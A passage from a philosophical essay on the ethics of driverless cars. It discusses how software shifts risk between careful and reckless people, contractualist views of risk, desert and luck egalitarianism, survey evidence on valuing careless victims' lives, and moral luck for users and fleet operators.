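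Lawmakers have acted on much smaller shifts of risk. Bonnefon describes bull bars, the metal tubes on the front of some cars, which slightly protect the occupants but make a collision worse for anyone on foot. A British study in 1996 estimated that they killed two or three more pedestrians a year in the United Kingdom, and after a long process the European Union banned them. Software can shift risk in the same way without any visible part to ban. If tens of thousands of cars each leave cyclists slightly less room when overtaking, no single manoeuvre is dangerous, but a few more cyclists and a few fewer passengers will die each year.

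However, no policy could satisfy Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition if it were taken literally, because dividing the population finely enough will always reveal a group whose risk has risen. Even a campaign against drunk driving raises the risk to some taxi drivers, since more of them will be on the road late on Saturday night. The condition is more plausible if it covers only groups, such as road workers, that a developer could identify at reasonable cost and whose risk rises by more than a trivial amount.

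Bonnefon questions using today's risks as the baseline. The present distribution of accidents results from drivers' reflexes and the roads they use, and nobody chose it as fair. If pedestrians already bear more than their fair share of the danger, a system that leaves their risk unchanged while protecting everyone else passes the test but does nothing about the unfairness.

### What could justify the system to each person?

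Much of the disagreement so far is about whether a person can object to the risk she faced or only to the harm she suffered. Philosophers have examined this question most closely within *contractualism*, the view that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the main statement of the view, holds that an act is wrong if it conflicts with principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject.

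*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives two rules for when a person can reasonably reject a principle. People can object only on their own behalf, so nobody can add up many people's complaints. And nobody can reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Under these rules, nobody may kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs.

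Contractualism therefore seems to support a careful person who suspects that others are sacrificing her life to lower total harm. But its rules are clear only when everyone knows who will suffer what. A company that deploys driverless cars changes people's chances of being hurt, and contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint about a chance. *Ex ante* contractualists measure it before the event and discount the harm by its improbability. *Ex post* contractualists count in full the harm that somebody will foreseeably suffer.

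### The ex ante view

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) sets out in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so about 1,000 would die. Frick prefers the risky vaccine. Suppose only one child, Ann, needed a vaccine. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to her on average and the safer one 8. Anybody who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, one can honestly tell each of them that the choice was in their own best interest.

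Frick would reject a third vaccine that also fails 1,000 children, but ones whom doctors can identify in advance from their genes. About as many children would die as with the risky vaccine, but those 1,000 would have no chance of survival. Even the vaccine that paralyses would be easier to justify to everyone. A driverless system resembles the risky vaccine if its errors are spread evenly, but is closer to the third if it regularly fails to recognise road workers.

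James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also recommends the ex ante view. James adds that a driver's chance of killing someone on one trip to the shop may be too small for the driver to consider, but an authority that can see the pattern over thousands of such trips may have to consider it when setting the rules. A robotaxi company can see the pattern across its whole fleet, so its position is closer to the authority's than to the driver's.

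The ex ante view gives careful people less protection than they might expect when their interests conflict with other people's. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones will die unless rescuers reach him, but the money for the rescue could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because a claim to escape certain death is stronger than any one miner's claim to a slightly safer mine.

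The same reasoning applies to the system that cut deaths by 40 per cent. Deploying it adds 0.6 in 100,000 to each careful person's risk, whereas keeping human drivers denies each reckless person a reduction of 56 in 100,000. The reckless person has by far the stronger claim, so the system should go ahead, even though it fails Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition. Careful people could object only by arguing that a reckless person's claim counts for less because he could have lowered his own risk by driving soberly.

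Road workers have a stronger objection. When errors cluster on them, each road worker's risk of harm rises by 50 in 100,000, while the risk to each of the other careful people falls by only about 5 in 100,000. No number of such small reductions can outweigh the road workers' complaint. Only the reckless, whose risk falls by 62 in 100,000 each, have a claim of similar strength.

Frick accepts that this disregard for numbers can go too far. If 1,000 other miners were at risk instead of 100, rescuing Jones would lead to about 20 deaths, and at some number like that Frick would let concern for total well-being override the contractualist verdict. Rüger objects that a theory loses much of its value if its defenders can borrow a different principle whenever it gives the wrong answer. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view handles many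 conflicts between saving the most people and saving those most at risk, but may be impossible to reconcile with all our moral intuitions.

### Does it matter that nobody knows who the victims are?

A more serious objection to the ex ante view is that it lets ignorance weaken a victim's complaint. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, illustrates this with a case from Sophia Reibetanz. A hundred labourers are about to till a field containing an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia doing so. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as the pneumonia would be for you. Each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of being the victim, so his complaint, discounted by that chance, is only a tenth as strong as yours. The ex ante view therefore seems to permit you to leave the mine in place. Reibetanz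 finds this unacceptable, because somebody will certainly be injured, and not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount the injury. James replies that you should treat the case as an easy rescue, in which the substantial danger to each labourer outweighs a mild illness.

Rüger's own example is harder to answer. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of thick glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, which would kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which would stop the bullets but leave each occupant with a minor permanent disfigurement (9.5 on a scale where full health is 10). If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, every contractualist would spare her. If the boxes are instead opaque and nobody, including the hostages, knows who is where, each hostage's expected score is 9.62 if the villain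 shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist must then let the person in the weak box die, even though the only change is that nobody can see who it is.

Software can create the same situation without anyone intending harm. A diagnostic tool might always miss a certain tumour in patients with an unusual anatomy, so the patients it will fail are already determined before anyone scans them. Until somebody investigates, every patient appears to run the same small risk, and nobody has a strong ex ante complaint. Once a hospital discovers the pattern, patients with that anatomy have a very strong one. A developer could therefore weaken these patients' ex ante complaints by not investigating whom its tool fails.

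Frick partly answers this with a version of the vaccine case in which only a very expensive test could identify the doomed children. He argues that giving the vaccine is still justifiable to everyone, because there are reasonable limits to what others must spend on finding out. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips a cheap test, such as comparing error rates across groups of patients, cannot use expense as an excuse. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) proposes a larger change, discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of by what the decision-maker knows. Patients with the unusual anatomy would then presumably keep their full complaint even while nobody could identify them.

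Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for another reason. A rule that forced a few randomly chosen people into painful and dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, since most people would gain from the research, but it would still be wrong. James answers that a person's interest in controlling her own body is what matters in this case, however small her chance of being picked. Driverless cars also differ from the experiments, which produce their benefit by using the victims, because a robotaxi doesn't protect anyone by injuring a pedestrian.

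### The ex post view

If ignorance shouldn't matter, the obvious alternative is to count the eventual victim's harm in full, as Reibetanz and the early Scanlon did, but this seems to forbid much of ordinary life. Endörfer considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance over a lifetime of being badly injured by falling debris, so about ten will be injured. Losing an arm is worse for a person than giving up air travel, and travellers can't combine their complaints, so on this view air travel would have to stop.

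Driving would have to stop for the same reason, whether or not the driver was human. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that such principles, extended to ordinary risky conduct, would rule out all action. Endörfer considers this too sweeping, because an ex post contractualist need not worry about risks so small that nobody is likely to be hurt. But a national fleet of cars will foreseeably kill someone. Scanlon has since adopted the ex ante view, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

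If society is going to have cars and has only to choose who drives them, people will die either way. On the ex post view, a careful person whom the software would kill has a complaint against deploying it, and a person whom a human driver would kill has an equally strong complaint against not deploying it. Scanlon lets the larger number decide when the strongest complaints on each side are equal, although critics dispute whether contractualists are entitled to that step. If they are, the 20,000 outweigh the 4,000, and even the exchange Lin found hardest to accept, 32,000 lives for 31,000, is permissible on the ex post view, even though that view takes each death most seriously.

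It also allows no complaint from a careful person whose risk has gone up but who is not harmed. To fix this, Suikkanen proposes letting people object both to the harm they suffer and to the risks they have to live with. A careful survivor of the 40 per cent system could then complain about her increased risk, and a careful victim could complain about both that risk and her death.

### What can the careful victim claim?

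Suppose a system has cut deaths by 82 per cent, and an error nobody could have prevented then badly injures a careful passenger. On the ex ante view, the decision to deploy the system did not wrong her, because it lowered her risk. But Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available with less risk. On that principle, if the company could cheaply have made the system safer still, the passenger can object to the risk she faced, even though human drivers would have exposed her to a greater one.

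She may also have a claim to compensation. Rahul Kumar, another ex ante contractualist, thinks air travel is justifiable to the people below if airlines take due care and compensate anyone injured by debris. Endörfer doubts that an ex ante contractualist can insist on the compensation. Suppose a farmer, Jeb, loses an arm to falling debris, and $500,000 would fully make up for it. His chance of injury was one in a million, so a promise of $500,000 if he was hit had the same expected value as 50 cents in advance. Before the accident, then, he had no reason to prefer the promise. But it would be callous to tell Jeb afterward that his 50 cents was all he was owed.

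The natural reply is that most people would prefer the promise of compensation, because they dislike large losses and buy insurance against them. Endörfer answers that they would still prefer cash if the advance payment were large enough, such as $10,000. But paying that to each of the ten million people under the flight paths would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten who are injured would cost about $5 million. Endörfer notes that contractualists may not add up costs across people and that each contributor's share might be small. Even with 100 million contributors, however, the advance payments would cost each of them $1,000, compared with 5 cents for compensating the injured. Contributors could reasonably object to paying that much, so the ex ante view can probably support compensation after the event in most realistic cases, though as good insurance and not as something owed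 because of what happened to Jeb.

On the ex post view, compensation is part of what makes the activity permissible. Because he was injured, Jeb can veto air travel unless he receives enough to make his remaining burden smaller than the burden on travellers of staying on the ground. For a serious injury, that means close to full compensation, which Robert Nozick defined as leaving the victim no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. Enough money and medical care might bring an injured passenger near that point, but no payment to her family can do so for a passenger who dies. The only justification left for her death is that human drivers would have killed more people.

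## Is harm worse when it falls on people who did nothing careless?

Anyone who justifies a death by pointing out that human drivers would have killed more people is counting every death equally, whether the victim is a drunk driver or a passenger asleep in a robotaxi. On the *desert-sensitive* view, by contrast, a risk is easier to accept when it falls on people who brought it on themselves, so a system that saves reckless drivers but kills some careful people who would otherwise have lived achieves less than the total number of deaths suggests. This is a claim about which outcome is better, so even someone with nothing at stake could accept it.

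### Desert, choice and control

The view that harm is worse when it falls on people who did nothing careless can rest on what careless people deserve, what they chose, or what they could control. *Desert* is what people merit because of how they acted. Someone who drives home drunk behaves badly and, on this reasoning, merits the consequences more than a sober driver would. Desert differs from responsibility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*, a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He is responsible for his death, which is why people praise him, but he did not deserve to die.

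The appeal to choice comes from *luck egalitarianism*, the view that inequalities from unchosen luck are unjust, while those that reflect people's choices may be fair. *Abandoning the Abandonment Objection* (Knight, 2015) quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between two kinds of luck, which is central to this view. *Option luck* is how a deliberate gamble turns out, where a person accepts a risk they "should have anticipated and might have declined". *Brute luck* is how all other risks turn out. In an example from an essay in Boston Review, you have bad brute luck if a truck runs a red light and hits you on a pedestrian crossing, but bad option luck if it hits you while you are jaywalking. The essay suggests that a society might insure its citizens against bad brute luck but not bad option luck.

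G. A. Cohen, another leading luck egalitarian, considered the distinction between choice and luck fundamental. Richard Arneson's *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) describes the luck egalitarian ideal as one in which the only remaining inequalities come from voluntary choice or "faulty conduct". Including faulty conduct matters for road crashes, because hardly any careless drivers choose to crash and many never choose to be careless. Arneson's own theory is less strict than this ideal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes a benefit more valuable the worse the recipient's life would otherwise go and the more the recipient deserves it. A drunk 20-year-old who is about to die deserves help less than a sober one, but he still has a strong claim to it because his life would otherwise be very short.

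The appeal to control starts from a difference in what people can do about their own risk. Drivers can slow down or not drive after drinking, whereas a robotaxi passenger can do little except refuse the ride. Control and choice usually go together, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who wavers over whether to prevent something until it is too late to do so. He controlled the outcome but arguably never chose it. A driver who keeps putting off replacing worn brakes is in much the same position.

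A drunk driver who dies against a tree behaved badly, took a gamble and could have avoided the crash, so all these grounds apply to him. In other cases, only some of them apply. A sober motorcyclist who skids on a patch of oil did nothing to deserve it, but she knowingly chose a dangerous way to travel. If a robotaxi passenger knew that the software sometimes makes mistakes and could have taken a bus, her injury looks like bad option luck, even though she behaved well and had no control over the car. A pedestrian whom the same car hits on a crossing has had bad brute luck. Choice alone therefore gives a weaker reason to object to the passenger's injury than to the pedestrian's, so someone who thinks that system errors are especially bad because they strike blameless people should appeal to desert or control.

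### Would the view abandon careless people?

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose 1999 critique gave luck egalitarianism its name. In an example that Knight quotes, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes an accident. When the emergency services find that he was at fault and uninsured, they leave him to die by the side of the road. Anderson argues that luck egalitarians must approve of this, because the driver's situation results from his own choices.

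Marc Fleurbaey raised a similar objection four years earlier with the case of Bert, a reckless and uninsured motorcyclist who needs treatment after a crash. Fleurbaey thinks that how much Bert stands to lose matters, as well as whether he is responsible. Someone can think it fair that Bert should pay for his wrecked motorcycle without thinking it fair that he should die.

The same point applies to desert. Nobody deserves to die for a moment's inattention, and probably nobody deserves to die for driving drunk. Courts do not punish careless drivers with anything close to death, even when they kill someone else. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver in the fatal Uber crash, received probation. If that was proportionate for endangering another person, death is far out of proportion for endangering oneself. A defender of desert can at most say that a careless person's death is somewhat less bad than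 a careful person's.

Human driving doesn't give people what they deserve either. In American drunk-driving crashes in 2024, almost two in five of the people killed were someone other than the drunk driver. Some were passengers who knew their driver had been drinking, so a luck egalitarian might say they gambled too, but others were presumably children. Many drunk drivers also get home without hurting anyone. Keeping human drivers to protect careful people would therefore be odd, since careless drivers are one of the main dangers careful people face.

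Carelessness is also partly a matter of luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes luck in people's circumstances from luck in the kind of person they are. A nurse driving home after a double shift is more likely to drift out of her lane than someone who slept well, and a man in a village without a night bus is more tempted to drive after drinking than one who lives above the pub. Some people are impulsive by temperament. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that once we allow for every kind of luck, the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point", which would leave no one responsible for anything.

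Knight resists that conclusion in the case of Anderson's driver. Millions of people share any given kind of disadvantaged upbringing, and very few of them die by the roadside after an illegal turn, so the driver can't plausibly blame his background. This is a good reply to the claim that background determines conduct, but a weaker one to the claim that background makes careless conduct more likely. That second claim is enough to suggest that a tired nurse deserves less of the blame than a rested driver who makes the same mistake.

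### How luck egalitarians reply

Luck egalitarians have answered the charge of abandonment in several ways. Soon after Anderson's article appeared, Christiano (1999) argued that they need not accept her description of their view. Others accept that the description fits a simple version of the view, but either deny that this matters in practice or add another principle.

Nicholas Barry argues that few real misfortunes are pure option luck, because people seldom know the full risks of what they do, outcomes often differ from what they expected, many risks are hard to avoid, and people choose from very unequal starting points. Luck egalitarians would therefore rarely have to leave anyone without help. Knight objects that a gamble can be deliberate even if the gambler has some of the facts wrong, and that bad option luck just means losing a bet one expected to win. Knight adds that people may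 have to gamble in some way, as when they choose an occupation, but they still choose which gamble to take. Both seem partly right about driving. Someone who can't get to work without a car has little choice about the ordinary risks of driving, but nobody has to drive drunk. Barry's reply is therefore a stronger case for helping most careless drivers than for helping the most reckless.

Another reply, suggested by Paula Casal, is to combine luck egalitarianism with a guarantee that everyone has enough, whatever they have done, so that choices affect only what people have above that minimum. The ambulance would then treat Anderson's driver. Knight objects that an absolute guarantee would make others give up too much when someone is only slightly below the minimum. Suppose that 100 units is enough and that people's own choices have left half the population with 200 and the other half with 99.9.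 Under the guarantee, it would be better to give everyone 100, which takes half of what the first group earned to give the second group almost nothing. The guarantee could also justify spending without limit on tiny improvements for one very ill patient. These are serious problems for a general theory of justice, but they hardly affect fatal crashes, because a person bleeding to death is far below any plausible minimum.

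Kok-Chor Tan reaches a similar result by narrowing the scope of luck egalitarianism. On his account, distributive justice governs only how people compare once their basic needs are met, and below that level a separate duty of humanity applies. Knight finds it implausible that a citizen's claim to cheap, life-saving treatment is a matter only of humanity, not justice. He also doubts that the state may force people to pay taxes for something justice does not require. Knight remains a luck egalitarian, however, and thinks other arguments can reconcile the view with public insurance for careless people.

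In the debate about abandonment, the only reason against rescuing someone is money. Replacing human drivers can involve a harder conflict. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (2018) discusses a case from Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin in which two people walk carelessly into the road in front of a driverless car. The car could spare them by swerving onto the pavement, where it would hit a pedestrian who did nothing wrong. It seems unfair for that pedestrian to suffer for the other two's carelessness, even though swerving would mean one fewer death. Someone can consistently oppose the swerve and still insist that an ambulance stop for Bert.

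Deploying a driverless system could resemble either case. If it lowers careful people's risk as well as reckless people's, saving the reckless doesn't harm the careful, and withholding the system because some of its beneficiaries don't deserve it would be like driving the ambulance past Bert. If the system raises careful people's risk, deploying it is more like the swerve, and how the reckless behaved becomes relevant. The most defensible form of the desert-sensitive view is that conduct matters when people's interests conflict, but gives no reason to let careless people be harmed when preventing it would hurt nobody else.

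### Whose deaths would people rather prevent?

British railways provide some of the best evidence on how people weigh harm to careless victims. British transport planners use a *value of preventing a fatality* to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay £20 on average to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together, they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. More than three quarters of the people who died on the railway had been behaving irresponsibly or illegally, so the industry wanted to know whether the public valued preventing these deaths as much as preventing others.

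Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)*, put the question to a nationally representative sample of 1,033 people. Respondents chose between two safety programmes that cost the same and would each prevent ten deaths of a different kind. If a respondent preferred one programme, the interviewer reduced the number of deaths it prevented until the two seemed equally good. Someone who thought saving two passengers was as good as saving ten trespassers therefore valued a trespasser's life at a fifth of a passenger's. Their internet survey of 1,957 people gave very similar results. The table shows some of the combined figures from Jones-Lee and Spackman, in which 1 is the value of saving an adult passenger who was behaving responsibly and would have died alone.

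| Person whose death the programme prevents | Relative value |
|---|---|
| Adult passenger in a large collision after a signal failure | 1.18 |
| Child trespasser taking a shortcut | 0.70 |
| Child trespasser committing vandalism | 0.51 |
| Adult trespasser taking a shortcut | 0.41 |
| Adult passenger leaning out of a window | 0.40 |
| Adult who jumps from a platform to commit suicide | 0.34 |
| Drunk adult passenger who falls from a platform | 0.33 |

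The discount is large for careless adults and smaller for children, whom people usually hold less responsible. But beliefs about what victims deserve can't explain all of the figures. Few people would say that a suicidal person deserves to die, yet respondents gave preventing a suicide about the same value as saving a drunk person. They may instead have valued it low because they thought the person had chosen to die, or that a barrier at one station would only send the person to another.

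The researchers recommended that the industry value the lives of irresponsible adults at about 40 per cent of the normal figure. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, the industry's safety board kept a single value for everyone, apparently because it doubted it could defend the discount in law.

The largest source of evidence on driverless cars is an online game. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Players saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and decided whom it should kill. In some scenarios, one group of pedestrians was crossing on a green signal and another on a red one. Players tended to spare those crossing legally, and this preference was the fourth strongest of the nine tested, behind sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young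 over the old. Inside Science reports that players in developed countries with strong laws and institutions spared jaywalkers less often.

The Moral Machine's players were volunteers, and the game made them choose which group to save. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happened when people could also choose equal treatment. When they had to choose, 87.7 per cent saved women over men, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent preferred it. In a follow-up with 843 Americans and more neutral wording, 92.6 per cent wanted the car to ignore gender, but 53.1 per cent still wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In a published reply, the Moral Machine team cited a separate part of the game in which more than 585,000 players set their preferences directly with sliders. Those players could give legal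 and illegal crossers equal weight, but they still strongly favoured people crossing legally.

Smaller experiments have given mixed results. In *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* (2022), participants thought it more moral to save a law-abiding pedestrian than one person who suddenly stepped into the road illegally, but they favoured saving ten people who had done so. That choice implies valuing each illegal crosser at more than a tenth of a law-abiding pedestrian, which fits the discounts in the rail surveys. In the 2018 study of socio-political acceptance, participants drove onto the pavement in about 90 per cent of trials if that would save more people, so being on the pavement gave pedestrians little protection.

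*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019) found the opposite of what its researchers expected. Its 608 participants were less willing to sacrifice a jaywalker than a pedestrian in the control condition. Among those who imagined themselves as the pedestrian, for example, 19 per cent sacrificed the jaywalker and 30 per cent the other pedestrian. But the researchers suspected that participants had misread the traffic light and thought the car was breaking the law, in which case the result is little evidence of how people judge jaywalkers.

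Researchers have also asked whether people accept risks more readily when they control them, a question that the engineer Chauncey Starr raised in 1969. In 1994 British Rail began to value preventing a death at £2 million when passengers had little or no control over the danger, and at about £715,000 when they had substantial control. The higher figure came from expert judgement. A study of the London Underground seemed to support part of the difference, since its participants valued preventing a death there about 50 per cent more than preventing one on the road. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) attributed this premium entirely to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and not to fear of large disasters.

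Most of that premium later disappeared. The original calculation averaged each participant's ratio, which can show a premium where none exists. If half the participants value preventing an Underground death at twice a road death and the other half value it at half a road death, the two groups cancel out, but the average of their ratios is 1.25. Jones-Lee and Spackman used a method that avoids this problem, put the premium at only 16 per cent, and concluded that people valued the two kinds of death about equally. A study in 1998 found that people valued preventing a rail death slightly less than preventing a road death, and a follow-up after a rail crash in London that killed 31 people found no difference. The evidence that people give less weight to careless victims is therefore stronger than the evidence that they put a premium on preventing deaths the victim could not control.

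None of this shows that a discount is justified. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't justify programming cars to follow it. Moral Machine players tended to save executives over homeless people, yet most gave the two equal weight when they set their preferences directly. The preference for people who obey the law deserves more attention because it appeared with both methods, and because conduct, unlike race, can be a reason to treat people differently. But the respondents who valued a drunk man's life at a third of a sober man's did not have to explain why. Some may have been thinking of what he deserved, and others may have felt contempt for him. And since most drivers think they are better than average, many respondents were probably judging someone they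 didn't expect to become.

### What a discount does to the numbers

The invented region of careful and reckless people shows how much a discount would matter. Human driving kills 12.7 people a year there, including 6.0 reckless people killed by their own driving. Suppose these 6.0 deaths count for less and all others count in full, including those of reckless people killed by someone else. The table shows how far total deaths must fall when everyone switches to software for the switch to count as an improvement. The rail researchers recommended the 40 per cent weight.

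| Weight on reckless people's self-inflicted deaths | Weighted deaths under human driving | Cut in deaths that the software must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.7 | 0% |
| 50% | 9.7 | 24% |
| 40% | 9.1 | 28% |
| 0% | 6.7 | 47% |

If self-inflicted deaths count in full, any cut in total deaths is an improvement. If they count half, the 6.0 self-inflicted deaths count as 3.0, and human driving has a weighted total of 9.7. To be an improvement, the software must then kill fewer than 9.7 people, a cut of 24 per cent from 12.7. In general, the required cut is the self-inflicted share of deaths (47 per cent) multiplied by the discount.

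The discount applies only to what people do. Once the software drives, a formerly reckless person's driving no longer endangers him. If a system error kills him in the back seat, his death counts as much as a careful person's. If the discount applied to the person instead, his death would count as a smaller loss even though he had stopped driving recklessly, as road-safety campaigns had asked him to.

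Giving self-inflicted deaths no weight can lead to the absurd result of rejecting a change that makes everyone safer. Suppose that the software cuts deaths by 46 per cent. A careful person's yearly risk falls from 7 to 6.9 in 100,000, and a reckless person's falls from 64 to 6.9. But the weighted total rises from 6.7 to 6.9, because the calculation ignores the 6.0 reckless people whose self-inflicted deaths the software prevents and counts in full the few whom it kills. In this example, any weight above 5 per cent avoids the problem.

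A moderate discount has the opposite weakness, because a system that harms careful people can still pass. The software that cuts deaths by 40 per cent leaves careful people slightly worse off, yet it passes easily at half weight because the reckless people's gain is so large that half of it still outweighs the careful people's loss. Ensuring that careful people don't end up worse off requires a separate rule about their risk, such as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's.

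American crash data suggest a smaller effect than the model does. Drunk drivers account for about 18 per cent of road deaths. If their deaths were given no weight, software would have to cut total road deaths by more than 18 per cent, and at the rail researchers' weight by more than 11 per cent. Both figures would be higher if the discount also covered sober people who died through their own speeding or inattention. But even the model's figure at zero weight, 47 per cent, is far below the 82 per cent by which Waymo's cars have reduced injury crashes. If the cars reduce deaths by anything close to that, a desert discount would not change the conclusion about them, though it could change the conclusion about software that was only slightly safer than human drivers.

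## Does automation remove moral luck or move it?

How harshly people judge a careless driver depends partly on chance. In an example from Nagel's *Moral Luck*, a lorry driver has not had his brakes checked recently. He will blame himself if a child runs into the road and dies because he can't stop, but he has little to reproach himself for if he never needs to brake hard. He is equally negligent in both cases, and he has no control over whether a child runs into the road.

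*Moral luck* is the dependence of blame or praise on things outside a person's control. Philosophers call it *resultant* luck when it concerns how an action turns out. Criminal law reflects this kind of luck by punishing attempted murder less than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet. Nagel finds this paradoxical because most people believe that nobody deserves blame for what he couldn't control, yet they blame a driver more for the same carelessness if it kills someone. In Nagel's view, both convictions persist on reflection.

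A driver can also be unlucky without being at fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child despite doing nothing wrong. Nobody should blame him, but he will feel worse than a bystander who saw it happen. Williams called this distress *agent-regret*. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* describes it as sorrow and the wish that one's own actions had not contributed to the outcome.

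Chance can decide who faces financial ruin, too. Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, describes two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who each glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on. Fate doesn't notice that the traffic has slowed, hits a motorcyclist called Hurt and leaves him in a wheelchair for life. Hurt sues for $5 million, a modest sum for such an injury, and Fate goes bankrupt. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, quotes the story along with a 1970 American government study, which found that "good" drivers in Washington, with no accident in five years, made at least nine errors in an average five minutes. That is more than 100 an hour, so almost every driver, like Fortune, makes errors that almost always cause no harm.

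In practice, insurance usually spares Fate from paying. In *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents*, Baker (2008) writes that American lawyers report that individual defendants almost never pay their own money after a car accident, and that lucky careless drivers help to cover the unlucky ones through their premiums. Insurance does less for Hurt. A typical compulsory policy covered only $25,000 per injured person, and if Fate had been driving carefully, Hurt would have had no claim against him. Baker therefore thinks legal scholars should worry less about the luck of drivers and more about the luck of victims.

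### What happens to the user's luck?

In a robotaxi, Fate could have looked at the shoes without risking blame or bankruptcy if the traffic slowed, because he would not have been driving. Automation can also improve people's luck in their circumstances. Someone who would have driven home drunk takes a robotaxi instead. He is no more considerate than before, but he is no longer in a situation where he would drive drunk.

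Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that all users of driverless cars should share the cost of crashes, and they reject blaming the user whose car crashed. People may want to blame him because he knew the car might hurt someone, but he did the same thing as every other user, and only bad luck sets him apart. If the car is safer than a human driver, he also put other people in less danger than an ordinary motorist does.

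Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think we make the same mistake when we blame ordinary drivers. On Nagel's account, a death adds no blame if the driver was faultless, but a great deal if he was even slightly negligent. They object that no driver is entirely faultless, because everyone who drives knowingly risks killing somebody, often on an unnecessary trip. Either luck affects the blame for every fatal crash, including the most careful driver's, or it suddenly matters enormously once a driver's conduct is slightly less than perfect. They consider both absurd and reject moral luck altogether.

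A defender can answer with a pattern that Nagel noticed in people's judgements, in which culpability is roughly the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. Suppose a death counts as 100 and a near miss as 1. A driver whose fault is 0.5 then has a culpability of 50 if he kills someone and 0.5 if he doesn't. For a driver whose fault is only 0.01, the figures are 1 and 0.01. Blame shrinks smoothly towards zero as fault does. But the formula still makes one driver 100 times as culpable as another who behaved identically, which critics of moral luck find unacceptable. Baker cites the philosophers David Enoch and Andrei Marmor, who hold that two equally careless drivers have the same moral standing whatever the outcome. The dispute hardly matters for the user of a well-maintained driverless car, because his fault is so close to zero that he deserves almost no blame on either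 view.

A user who has to supervise the car is still exposed to moral luck. In the Prindle Institute's *Driving with the Machine*, a philosopher rides in a Tesla whose owner, Charlie, watches the software and takes the wheel when it does something wrong. If Charlie looked away and the car killed someone, he would be in the same position as Nagel's lorry driver. Supervision may even make his luck worse. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite German figures of about one injury crash per 1.46 million kilometres. At that rate, someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would go almost a century before their attention mattered. Nearly everyone will look away sometimes, and which few take the blame will depend on chance. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) borrows the term "moral crumple zones" for systems that direct blame at users who had no say in the design.

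The Prindle Institute's essay adds that even a blameless user should feel a special regret at having taken the car out that day and be willing to apologise. That seems right for Charlie, who owns the car and chose to let the software drive. It is less convincing for a robotaxi passenger, who is more like a bus passenger, and few people would expect a bus passenger to apologise for harm the bus caused.

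### The operator's near-certain total

A company that runs driverless cars has a very different kind of luck from a driver's. If a careless trip has a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, a man who makes one every day for 50 years has less than a 2 per cent chance of ever killing anyone. If driverless cars cut the American death rate by 82 per cent, a fleet that drove about 47 billion miles a year, or 1.4 per cent of all American road travel, would expect 100 deaths a year.

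When a very large number of trips each carry a tiny, independent risk of death, the number of deaths follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is the square root of the expected number. If 100 deaths are expected in a year, the standard deviation is 10, and the total will fall between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20.

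| | Expected deaths per year | Chance of a year with no deaths | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who makes one careless trip a day | 0.0004 | 99.96% | 0 |
| Small operator | 1 | 37% | 0 to 3 |
| Large fleet | 100 | practically zero | 80 to 120 |

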